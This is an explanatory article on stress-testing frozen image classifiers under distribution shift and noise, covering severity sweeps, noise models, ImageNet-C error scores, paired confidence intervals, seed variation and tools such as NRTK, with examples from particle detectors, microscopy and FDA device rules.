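# Stress-testing a trained image classifier under distribution shift and noise without retraining

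## What it means to stress-test a frozen classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of cell, or X-ray photons and stray electrons. Developers train most modern classifiers by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program gives the right answers on a collection of labelled examples. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the images keep changing as cameras age, operators mount samples at an angle, dust settles on a lens, or a hospital buys a different scanner.

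A stress test measures how much distribution shift and noise a classifier can tolerate. The tester starts with images whose correct classes are known, then rotates or shears them, adds noise or covers part of them. The tester makes the disturbance stronger step by step and records where accuracy and confidence drop. The classifiers here are frozen, meaning that nobody can or may retrain them, so the test serves to find the conditions under which people should stop relying on them, not to improve them.

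### From pixels to a stated confidence

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in a greyscale image and usually three values per pixel in a colour one. A preprocessing step resizes the grid and rescales the values. The classifier then passes the numbers through a series of layers that each compute weighted sums of their inputs and, in nearly all designs, apply a simple nonlinear function to the results. In a convolutional neural network, a very common design, the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so they respond to local patterns such as an edge or a bright spot. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both estimated during training and stored with the weights.

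The last layer produces one number per class, the class score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, an imaginary classifier sorts electron-microscope images of nanoparticles into rods, spheres and cubes. If its scores for one image are 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, giving confidences of 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier outputs "rod" with a stated confidence of 84%.

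The confidences always add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". It assigns a class even to an image of pure noise, sometimes with high confidence. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the confidences, so they measure only how far the top class leads the others, not how closely the image resembles anything from training.

### What a held-out test leaves open

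The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the images used in training, including any artificial variation the developers added. It can be very narrow. In *Development and Evaluation of a CNN-Based Charged-Particle Event Rejection Algorithm*, Shen, Kondo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network for a future X-ray satellite. The network separates X-ray photons, which leave compact spots on the detector, from charged particles, which tend to leave tracks. The X-ray examples came from radioactive iron-55 placed in front of the detector, and the particle examples came from strontium-90, which emits electrons. The team collected about 800 events of each kind, trained on a random four-fifths of them, and measured 99.04% accuracy on the rest.

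Such a held-out test guards against memorisation, since none of its images were used in training. The training and test images otherwise share the same conditions, with the same detector, detector temperature, two sources and source distance. The test set is a fifth of 1,600 events, or about 320, so the 99.04% accuracy reflects roughly three mistakes. In frames that the team recorded separately under the same exposure conditions, the network misclassified 59 of 1,893 electron events (3.1%) as X-rays. Conditions in orbit will differ much more. The iron source emits X-rays near 6 keV, while the mission targets X-rays between 0.4 and 4 keV, and in space protons will hit the detector as well as electrons. Shen and colleagues state that their data cannot establish how the classifier performs over the full mission band, and that its performance on protons remains to be evaluated.

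A change in how often each class occurs can also make more of the accepted events false, even if the images look the same as those in the laboratory. The training set held about as many X-rays as particles, but in orbit particles may dominate. If a hundred particles arrived for every X-ray, then at the laboratory error rates (3.1% of electrons accepted, 98.1% of X-rays accepted) about three particles would get through for each genuine X-ray, and three quarters of the accepted events would be false.

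The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which a 2025 edition has since replaced, recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This is an improvement, but it still yields one accuracy figure for whatever mixture of conditions those sites had. That figure does not show which condition lowered accuracy, or how much of that condition the classifier could have tolerated.

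### The vocabulary, in one example

The nanoparticle classifier illustrates the remaining terms, with invented figures. It is a *frozen classifier* if its weights, stored normalisation statistics and preprocessing all stay fixed throughout the test. Its training images came from one microscope and showed particles on a clean film under a strong electron beam. A user now records images with a weaker beam, a dirtier film and a slightly skewed scan. Each of these changes is a *distribution shift*, meaning any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of images the classifier now receives.

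To study the lean by itself, the tester applies a *perturbation*, a controlled change to a test image. The perturbation here is shear, which slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height. The strength of the shear is its *severity*, measured in physical units where possible, here degrees. In a *severity sweep*, the tester runs the classifier on the same 500 labelled images at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, then plots accuracy against angle to get the *accuracy curve*. A classifier might get 96% right at 0 degrees, which is its *clean accuracy*, then 95%, 91%, 78% and 55%. The *failure point* is the severity at which accuracy first drops below the laboratory's requirement. If that requirement is 90%, the failure point lies between 10 and 15 degrees. A single image also has a failure point. For example, the classifier may label one rod correctly up to 15 degrees and incorrectly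 at 20.

A stress test assumes that the perturbation is *label-preserving*, meaning that the correct class stays the same and remains recognisable. A sheared rod is still a rod, but shearing a cube turns its square outline into a slanted parallelogram. If one of the other classes were a particle with that outline, the correct label would change once the shear angle was large enough, and errors beyond that angle would be faults of the test.

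To simulate the weaker beam, the tester needs a *noise model*, a mathematical rule for generating artificial noise that specifies how the noise depends on brightness and on neighbouring pixels. One simple model draws each pixel from a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, independently of its neighbours. To simulate the dirt on the film, the tester adds *localised contamination*, which is unwanted structure confined to part of the image, such as a flake beside a particle, a scratch or a dead pixel.

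*Calibration* is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with about 84% confidence, about 84% should be labeled correctly. If only 60% are correct when the images are tilted, the classifier has become overconfident, which an accuracy curve alone will not show.

### Attacks, augmentation and adaptation

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) describes a stress test as pushing a system beyond its normal operating conditions to expose weaknesses, while still meeting its intended specification. For a vision model, the paper takes this to mean using images that differ visibly from the usual test set but stay within its domain and keep their labels. Several other procedures also use altered images and are easy to confuse with stress tests.

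An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a particular classifier fail. The attacker guides the search using the responses of that classifier or a similar model. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists adversarial attacks separately from distribution shifts and from noisy or distorted inputs. Sensor noise is not chosen to cause errors, so a classifier may withstand a lot of it and still fail under a tiny change that an attacker selects. The success rate of an attack is also not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

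The border is not perfectly sharp, and the method of Sivakumar and colleagues is close to it. They edit a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", generate images from the edited captions, and discard any image in which an object detector finds no dragonfly. They keep the remaining image on which a stand-in classifier does worst, and repeat the process for up to three rounds. The accuracy of the image classifiers they tested fell by about 45% on these images, which were selected for being hard. A severity sweep has no such selection step. The tester fixes the perturbation beforehand and counts every image, so the result can describe how often the classifier fails at a given severity.

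Augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set, and a stress test may use the same alterations. Shen and colleagues rotated their training images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and mirrored them, because particle tracks have no preferred direction. The training distribution then includes those orientations, so a later test at 90 degrees measures how well the augmentation worked, not how the classifier performs on unfamiliar images. Anyone who tests a frozen classifier should therefore find out what augmentation was used to train it, though that record is often missing.

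Test-time adaptation changes the model during use. A common form recomputes the normalisation statistics from each incoming batch of images, and other forms also adjust some of the weights, without labels. This can help a great deal under distribution shift, but it means the test no longer measures the frozen classifier, and the adapted model's answer for an image may depend on the other images in the batch. A tester can also unfreeze a classifier by accident by leaving a PyTorch network in training mode, where it normalises each batch by that batch's own statistics and updates the stored ones.

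### Why the weights stay as they are

In some devices the trained weights are part of the physical structure, so retraining would mean fabricating new parts. *Anti-Interference Diffractive Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Object Recognition* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for the handwritten digits 0 to 5 made of two silicon plates. Each plate has a 100 by 100 grid of pillars, and each pillar's diameter, one of sixteen sizes, encodes a trained value. Terahertz radiation passes through both plates and concentrates in one of six regions, which indicates the digit. With other objects moving in the scene, the simulated network reached 87.4% accuracy on 6,000 images and the physical one reached 86.7%. The physical test had only 60 samples, so its figure is uncertain by about nine points either way.

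Electronic circuits can be just as rigid because programmable weights cost more. For one superconducting design, *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) puts the logic for programmable weights at 6.8 to 11 times the cost of hard-wired ones, not counting the memory to store them. *HaShiFlex* (2025) describes a compromise, an image-classifier chip with hard-wired convolution layers and a programmable last layer, so an owner could retrain the final decision but not the features it depends on. Even fixed weights can change over time, since radiation damage can age the weights of a chip mounted on a particle detector.

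Retraining is difficult for instruments in orbit for a different reason, which is the lack of full images to train on. Shen and colleagues designed their network for HiZ-GUNDAM, a satellite that should launch in the 2030s. Its radio link cannot carry full detector images, so the software on board has to pick out X-ray events and transmit only details such as their position and energy. New weights are still possible, since the network has only 9,411 trainable parameters and the team suggests retraining it periodically as radiation degrades the detector.

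Nobody can also label events in orbit the way they were labeled in the laboratory, by knowing which radioactive source stood in front of the detector. Shen and colleagues acknowledge some ambiguity even in the laboratory labels. In other cases the original training data are gone, for example because a research group inherited a former student's weights without the images, or because a hospital had to delete the scans. The group could still train the network further on new images, but networks trained on a narrow new set tend to lose accuracy on the old one, and without the old images no one can measure the loss.

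A customer who rents a classifier through a vendor's interface has what Gupta and Passerone, writing about attackers, call black-box access, which means the customer can see the output for each query but not the architecture or the weights. This is enough for a stress test, although calibration can't be measured if the interface returns only a label. Black-box access does not allow retraining. The customer also can't confirm that the model is frozen, because the vendor may replace it between two runs. Submitting the same reference images at the start and end of every sweep will catch most such replacements.

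Medical device regulation adds a legal reason to keep a classifier frozen. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with US marketing authorisation. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the manufacturer needs to change it later. The manufacturer can avoid this for planned changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that follow it need no new submission. The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, has been final since August 2025 and still sets out when a change requires a new submission (Brown and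 Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency's wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime remains a draft, which it hopes to finalise in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical program that analyses skin lesions and was validated with one specific camera. If the manufacturer's plan covers phones whose cameras meet a stated minimum, the manufacturer may add two such phones after showing equivalent performance. The plan doesn't cover thermographic cameras, so a version for them needs a new submission. The phone example doesn't mention retraining. The new cameras are a distribution shift, and the manufacturer has to show that the classifier withstands it.

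### What a test can still decide

Even when a classifier's weights are fixed, its users can sometimes change the conditions in which it operates. The simplest outcome of a sweep is a limit on use. For example, the laboratory with the tilted scan accepts images tilted by up to 10 degrees and records the others again.

It is often better to turn the limit found in a stress test into a tolerance for the instrument. In *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested an optical digit classifier by shifting the small region in which a sensor reads the light and recording the accuracy at each offset. Their device uses a programmable mirror array, so its weights are not fixed, but a fixed device would need the same test. Accuracy fell below 80% at an offset of 10% of the region's diameter, and to roughly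 32% at an offset of about 36.5%. An engineer can read a mounting tolerance directly from such a curve. Retraining with random distortions of the light's phase kept accuracy on digits above 88% even at an offset of 26%, but a frozen device can't be retrained, so its owner has to buy a better mount.

Another option is to clean the inputs, for example with a filter that removes noise before classification. The filter changes the preprocessing, so the filter and classifier together form a new frozen system that needs its own sweep. The sweep should include the undisturbed images, because the filter may also remove fine detail that the classifier relies on.

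A user can also refer doubtful images, typically those below some confidence threshold, to a person. The tester then records, at every severity, the share of images that would be referred and the classifier's accuracy on the rest. The scheme works only if confidence falls when accuracy does, because an image misclassified with 95% confidence would not be referred. Another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a program that checks feeding tubes on chest radiographs, is more cautious. The program only moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue, so an image it fails to flag waits longer, but a radiologist still reads it.

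Rejecting the model is sometimes the right decision, but that depends on the accuracy the user needs, which a stress test can't determine. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) reports on a model that turns program files into images and looks up the closest known example. The top match was right 94% of the time on clean images and more than 84% of the time under every perturbation tested, with rotation of up to 10 degrees doing the most harm. The paper calls this a reasonable level of robustness, and it is for a user who needs 80%. A user who needs 90% would have to keep rotated images away from the model or not use it. Users should set their requirement before running the test so that the result doesn't influence it.

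## Designing and scoring a severity sweep

A severity sweep starts from the user's requirement, such as the 90% accuracy that the laboratory with the nanoparticle classifier needs. The tester then fixes everything except the images, using one file of weights, inference mode, and one version of the software that loads, resizes and normalises each image, since two libraries can shrink the same picture slightly differently. Before perturbing anything, the tester runs the clean images twice and compares the class scores. If the scores differ, either the model isn't frozen or the hardware rounds differently from run to run, and the tester must measure that variation before attributing a half-point drop to added noise.

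### Choosing the perturbations and their range

The perturbations should come from a list of what can change when the classifier is in use. The nanoparticle laboratory needs an axis for shear in degrees, one for dose in electrons per pixel, and one for the share of the image covered by dirt. Testing with artificial snow won't help this laboratory decide anything.

On each axis, the tester marks the range that the training images covered. If the developers had augmented the nanoparticle images with shears of up to 8 degrees, for example, only the points from 10 degrees upwards would test the classifier on unfamiliar images. A sweep that stopped at 10 degrees would have found 91% accuracy and missed the fall to 55% at 20 degrees. The sweep should run well past the training range, until accuracy is clearly below the requirement or people can no longer recognise the images. A few widely spaced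 severities will find the drop, and a second run with closer spacing can locate it more precisely.

A severity sweep can easily go past the point where people can recognise the images. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representations, leaves out the strongest level of a widely used set of corrupted photographs because the corruption often hides the object. A tester can check for this by asking a few people to label a sample of the most severe images without seeing the originals. If they label only 70% correctly, 60% accuracy from a classifier on those images is hardly a fault.

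Some perturbations have no natural unit or published scale. For six simulated sensor faults, such as dead pixels, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) sets five severity levels each before running any model. It compares clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset using two standard similarity measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the average squared pixel error with the square of the full brightness range. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The weakest level needed a PSNR near 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6% of the brightness range. The strongest needed a PSNR near 12 to 14 decibels, which corresponds to an error of 20 to 25%, and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40.

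Fixing the levels in advance stops a tester from picking, even unconsciously, levels that suit a favourite model. But PSNR is a poor measure of how severe a geometric change is, since a small rotation misaligns every edge and lowers the score while leaving the object recognisable. A microscopist also can't tell from a PSNR of 13 decibels whether the instrument will ever produce such an image, so physical units are better where they exist.

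### Perturbing at the right point in the pipeline

An artificial disturbance should enter at the same stage as the real one, because later steps change it. The specimen tilts before the detector records anything. The detector then counts electrons or photons, its electronics add noise, and a converter clips the signal to a limited range. Software rescales, resizes and normalises the image last.

Whether noise is clipped depends on where the tester adds it. Suppose a dark background pixel has a value of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The camera's converter clips negative values to 0, so the average background rises from 5 to about 11. If the tester adds the noise after normalisation instead, the average does not change and many pixels become darker than black, which is impossible in an image from that camera. Accuracy on such images may be higher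 or lower than in real use, and the sweep alone does not show which.

Resizing can make a larger difference. Suppose the preprocessing shrinks images from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side by averaging 4-by-4 pixel blocks. This divides the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by four, so noise of the same nominal strength is four times too strong if the tester adds it after shrinking.

Some pipelines also stretch each image so that its brightest pixel becomes white. If the particles peak at 200 counts, a single faulty pixel at 4,000 then squeezes them into the darkest 5% of the range. A tester who adds the faulty pixel after the stretch will miss this failure.

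Often only the final 8-bit images are available. The tester may be able to undo the rescaling approximately but can't recover clipped values, and should record the stage at which they applied the perturbation.

### The zero-severity control and shared random draws

The tester next passes the clean images through the perturbation code with the severity set to zero, including any step that saves and reloads files. This control should match the clean accuracy. If the clean images give 96% and the control gives 94%, the code is lowering accuracy by two points, perhaps by rounding, recompressing the files or swapping colour channels, and that loss will affect every point on the curve. The control can't detect every such problem, since a rotation by exactly 0 degrees skips the interpolation that slightly blurs the image at other angles.

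Every severity should use the same images and, where possible, the same random draws. For Gaussian noise, the tester draws one pattern g_i for image x_i from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and then forms

noisy image = x_i + σ g_i

for each noise strength σ. The pattern stays the same and only gets stronger. With a new pattern each time, an image near the boundary between two classes might fail at σ = 10, pass at 15 and fail again at 20 by luck alone. Poisson noise changes shape with brightness, so scaling doesn't work. The tester can instead keep one random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and look up the matching quantile of the Poisson distribution at every dose. For dirt, the same flakes can grow in the same places. Repeating the whole sweep with a few other sets of draws then shows how much the result depends on the particular patterns.

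The class scores of every image at every severity are worth saving along with the accuracies, because nearly all the later analysis depends on them and the files are small.

### Combined perturbations

Disturbances often occur together. Suppose shear in the scan alone lowers the nanoparticle classifier's accuracy by five points, and a low beam dose alone lowers it by four. If the losses added up, accuracy would fall from 96% to 87%, but the two together might reduce it to 78%. Only testing them together can show this. Testing every combination of five shear angles and five doses takes 25 runs, and the tester can then draw the boundary between the combinations that meet the requirement and those that don't.

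The order of the steps also matters. Rotating an image involves interpolation, which smooths away some of any noise already added, so noise keeps its full strength only if it is added after the rotation. The right order usually follows from how the instrument forms the image. A specimen tilts before the detector adds noise, so the geometric change comes first.

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, tried applying pairs of perturbations in both orders. They made 69 versions of a set of 500 small colour photographs, pairing salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) with either Gaussian noise or rotations of up to 60 degrees. The network VGG-19, trained only on clean images, classified 94.9% of the clean set correctly and 86.4% of its worst set. Another network, ResNet-50, fell from 91.2% to 85.5%. With 500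 images, an accuracy near 85% is uncertain by about three points either way, so the test can't detect small differences between the two orders. The published summary also pools all 69 sets, so it doesn't show whether a pair of perturbations lowers accuracy more than its two parts do.

Six perturbations can be combined in 1,950 ordered sequences of two or more, even with a single severity for each. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests all 30 ordered pairs of six image changes and only a sample of the longer sequences, 160 combinations in all. That seems a sensible compromise for most testers, who should also add any longer combination they know occurs in practice.

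### Scores for a single classifier

The basic result is the accuracy curve,

A(s) = (number of images classified correctly at severity s) / n

where n is the number of test images. A single curve can hide a class that has collapsed. The nanoparticle classifier's 78% at 15 degrees could consist of 97% for rods, 96% for spheres and 41% for cubes, if the three classes are equally common. A laboratory that studies cubes would want to know, so the tester should draw one curve per class and note which wrong class the errors go to.

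The tester can estimate the failure point by drawing a straight line between the measurements just above and below the required accuracy. Accuracy was 91% at 10 degrees and 78% at 15, so the line crosses the 90% requirement at about 10.4 degrees. The tester can also record a failure point for each image. CNS-Bench, a benchmark of generated images, also uses failure points. The classifier will get a few images wrong and then right again at a higher severity. The tester should still count the first failure, but many such recoveries suggest that the classifier was close to guessing.

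Measuring the stability of a classifier's predictions requires no labels, so a laboratory can use field images that nobody has classified. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measured the flip probability, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes as an image slowly rotates, shifts or zooms. In the rotation sequences, the prediction changed in 13.1% of pairs for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and about half as often for the newer ResNet-50. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's internal description of an image moves under nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes of brightness. It found six large models from OpenAI and Meta generally non-robust by this measure, which could also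 be used to predict how much the accuracy of later tasks would suffer. Neither measure replaces a labelled test, because a stable prediction can still be wrong.

### ImageNet-C and its two error scores

Most later sweeps borrow their layout from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities each, giving 75 altered versions of the whole set:

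- noise: Gaussian, shot (Poisson) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Researchers can tune a method on four extra corruptions instead of the 15 used for testing. Rotation and shear appear only in the companion set of slowly changing sequences, where the changes are deliberately small.

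To combine 75 error rates into one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each classifier with AlexNet. Write E_s,c for the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s A_s,c

with both sums running over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

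A classifier can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error at every severity:

relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_s,c − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_s,c − A_clean)

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE, which measures how much accuracy a classifier loses, compared with AlexNet. The two scores can disagree:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
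|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more from its level on clean images. For example, elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions of the image. Averaged over the five severities, it raises AlexNet's error by 21 points, from 43.5% to 64.6%. It raises ResNet-50's error by 31 points, from 23.9% to about 55%, which is still nearly ten points lower than AlexNet's.

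Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The relative score supports that conclusion, but it favours classifiers that already do poorly on clean images. AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise was 88.6%, so it could not have risen much further, and a classifier that guessed at random would get a perfect score of zero because noise would not change its error. Someone choosing between two frozen classifiers should go by the absolute error under the expected conditions. The relative score is more useful for finding out whether a good result under noise comes from tolerance of noise or just from low error on clean images. The larger ResNeXt-101 did better on both scores, so greater accuracy doesn't have to reduce tolerance.

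Both scores have weaknesses as templates for a laboratory. They give mild and severe corruption equal weight, although a user may encounter severity 1 every day and never encounter severity 5. An average over five levels also can't show whether accuracy declined gradually or dropped sharply between two levels. The images in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has some compression damage. The relative score subtracts the error on the original photographs, not on zero-severity copies compressed in the same way, so it includes that damage in the measured effect of the noise.

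### How precise the measured drop is

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, and 900 of the same images after a perturbation. Both figures would change somewhat with another 1,000 images. The Wilson interval gives a range for the accuracy p that is reliable even near 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the clean accuracy lies between about 93.5% and 96.2%, and the perturbed accuracy between about 88.0% and 91.7%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when every answer is right. For 500 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval still extends down to 99.2%.

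For the drop of five points, the tester should use the fact that both runs contain the same images:

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 880 | 70 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 30 |

The classifier lost 70 images and gained 20. The other 910 came out the same way twice and add nothing to the difference. With b images lost and c gained, the 95% margin on the drop is

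1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 1.8 points here, so the drop is 5.0 ± 1.8 points. Treating the two runs as if they used unrelated images gives ± 2.3 points, and the tester would need about 1,570 images in each run to get back to ± 1.8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same paired calculation for comparing language models, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra data.

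McNemar's test checks whether a drop in accuracy could be due to chance, and it also uses only the images that switched between correct and incorrect. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, describes several versions of the test and notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, also favour the mid-p version over the stricter exact test. With 70 losses and 20 gains, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is well under one in a million. Strong enough noise always does some harm, so testing whether a drop is real is rarely informative in a stress test. The test is more useful for comparing two frozen classifiers, or one classifier with and without a noise filter, at the same severity.

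This uncertainty also affects the failure point. The nanoparticle classifier got 91% of 500 images right at 10 degrees, with an interval of 88.2% to 93.2%, so its true accuracy there may already be below 90%. At 5 degrees, the lower end of the interval is 92.7%. A cautious laboratory would set its limit at 5 degrees or test about 3,500 images at 10 degrees. If the result were again 91%, the lower end of the interval would reach 90%.

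When the same 1,000 images are each tested with ten noise patterns, the 10,000 results are not independent. If, at some severity, 850 images are always right, 50 are always wrong, and 100 are right half the time depending on the pattern, accuracy is 90%. One pattern per image gives a margin of error of ± 1.9 points. Ten patterns reduce it to ± 1.6, and even an infinite number would barely reduce it further, because repeated draws only reduce uncertainty about the 100 images whose results vary. They don't show how the classifier handles images outside the set. Treating the 10,000 results as independent would give a margin of ± 0.6, which is far too narrow.

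Miller splits the variance of a score in the same way, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of each answer, and only the second part shrinks with repetition. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrects for such groups of related results with a standard factor, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of results per group, and ICC (intra-cluster correlation) measures how similar results within a group are. In the example the ICC is 0.72, so ten draws per image give a design effect of 7.5. The 10,000 results therefore carry as much information as about 1,330 separate images.

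The same correction applies to images that share an origin, such as 50 particles cropped from one micrograph or 20 scans of one patient. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the margin of error. So ten micrographs with 50 particles each may give a much less precise estimate than 500 micrographs with one particle each.

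### One frozen model and its architecture

The intervals above describe one set of weights and don't cover how results would vary if the same network were trained again. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 50 ResNet-50 networks trained identically except for the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On clean ImageNet photographs, their accuracies were nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most strongly pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Clean accuracy did not usefully predict which networks would be more accurate on corrupted photographs.

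The effect also appears in medical classifiers. The same study fine-tuned ten copies of a network that grades diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start. In two of the copies, stated confidence matched actual results almost equally well on every camera type in the training data, but on a camera type missing from that data, it matched markedly better in one copy than in the other.

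A severity sweep of one ResNet-50 therefore can't support a claim about ResNet-50s in general, however many images it uses. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) used simulations to estimate how much variation between seeds matters when researchers compare training methods in medical imaging. If accuracy varies by about one point between seeds, a one-point lead for one method is likely to be a false alarm whatever the size of the test set, and even a six-point lead is doubtful with fewer than 300 test images. Their seed variation came from datasets with only a few hundred images, so the figures may be too pessimistic for larger datasets.

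Variation between seeds doesn't affect the owner of a frozen classifier who wants to know how one particular set of weights performs. But it does mean the owner can't rely on a published sweep of the same network trained separately, and needs a new sweep if the supplier retrains the model, even on the same data.

### Predicting which distortions cause failure

A sweep over many combined distortions can require a lot of computation. In *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by training a second, much simpler model while keeping the image classifier frozen. The second model receives only the distortion settings, such as a rotation of 20 degrees with 10% less light, and predicts whether the classifier's accuracy will meet a given requirement.

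The study covered six axes: scale, rotation up to 90 degrees, horizontal shift, vertical shift, brightness and rain. For each of six image collections, Nguyen and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy at 600 combinations of settings and labelled each combination "reliable" or "non-reliable". Random sampling was wasteful because most combinations ruin the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the source of the small photographs that Dai and Berleant used, only 27 of 600 random combinations met the 85% requirement.

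They therefore chose the combinations one at a time. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface through the accuracies measured so far, supplies an expected accuracy μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested combination. The next test goes to the combination with the highest value of

β σ + (μ − h)

where h is the required accuracy and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. This steers the sampling towards combinations that will probably pass or that nobody knows much about, and it found 130 reliable combinations on CIFAR-10 instead of 27. A standard technique called SMOTE then created extra artificial examples of the rarer "reliable" label, and the team trained five common types of predictor on the result.

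The team checked the predictors by measuring the true outcome at 4,096 other combinations. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if most of the combinations predicted to be reliable are reliable and the predictor finds most of the reliable ones. The average F1 ranged from 0.53 on pictures of clothing to 0.80 on an easy subset of ImageNet, and was 0.76 on CIFAR-10. These scores were 0.02 to 0.09 higher than those from random sampling with the same rebalancing.

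The predictor reduces the number of measurements from 4,096 to 600, but its predictions aren't good enough to rely on alone. On CIFAR-10, 212 of the 4,096 combinations were truly reliable. If an F1 of 0.76 reflected equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, the predictor would correctly identify about 160 of them and wrongly label about 50 others as reliable. For a safety limit, false positives are the more serious error. It is therefore sensible to use the predictor to find the promising region, then measure accuracy directly at the settings the user intends to allow. Each predictor also applies to only one classifier, one kind of image and one requirement.

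### Software for running a sweep

A short script is enough for a simple sweep, and the code that generates ImageNet-C is public. The *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* is a more general, free Python package that Kitware develops with US defence funding. The NRTK *v1.0.0* release notes list 27 perturbations, a component that chains several of them, and four "factories" that step through a range of settings. Some perturbations physically model a camera, so a tester can set the severity of vibration, for example, as the size of the sensor's movement. The geometric perturbations cover cropping, shifting, rotation and scaling, but not shear. A tester can add shear through NRTK's link to Albumentations, a library of image transformations.

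Since NRTK v0.27.0, random perturbations produce different noise on every run unless the tester sets a seed. The "is_static" option restarts the random sequence after each image, so the same image always gets the same noise. But it also gives every image of the same size the same noise pattern, so a tester who wants different patterns should set a separate seed for each image. Version 0.27.0 also removed NRTK's scoring functions, so the tester or other software must compute the accuracy curves, failure points and intervals. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis, 2026) provides a worked notebook with a full parameter sweep, although its example detects objects in aerial images instead of classifying whole images.

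Kitware's *Validation and Trust* page for NRTK (2026) describes the perturbations as "indicative rather than authoritative" and says they should not serve as the only evidence for a model, as a basis for certification or as a precise forecast of real performance. In February 2026, the comparison of these perturbations with genuinely degraded images was still in progress. The page also warns that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce the effect of both arising together in a sensor. The default settings assume ordinary colour photographs, so a user with an electron microscope or a particle detector has to supply a suitable noise model.

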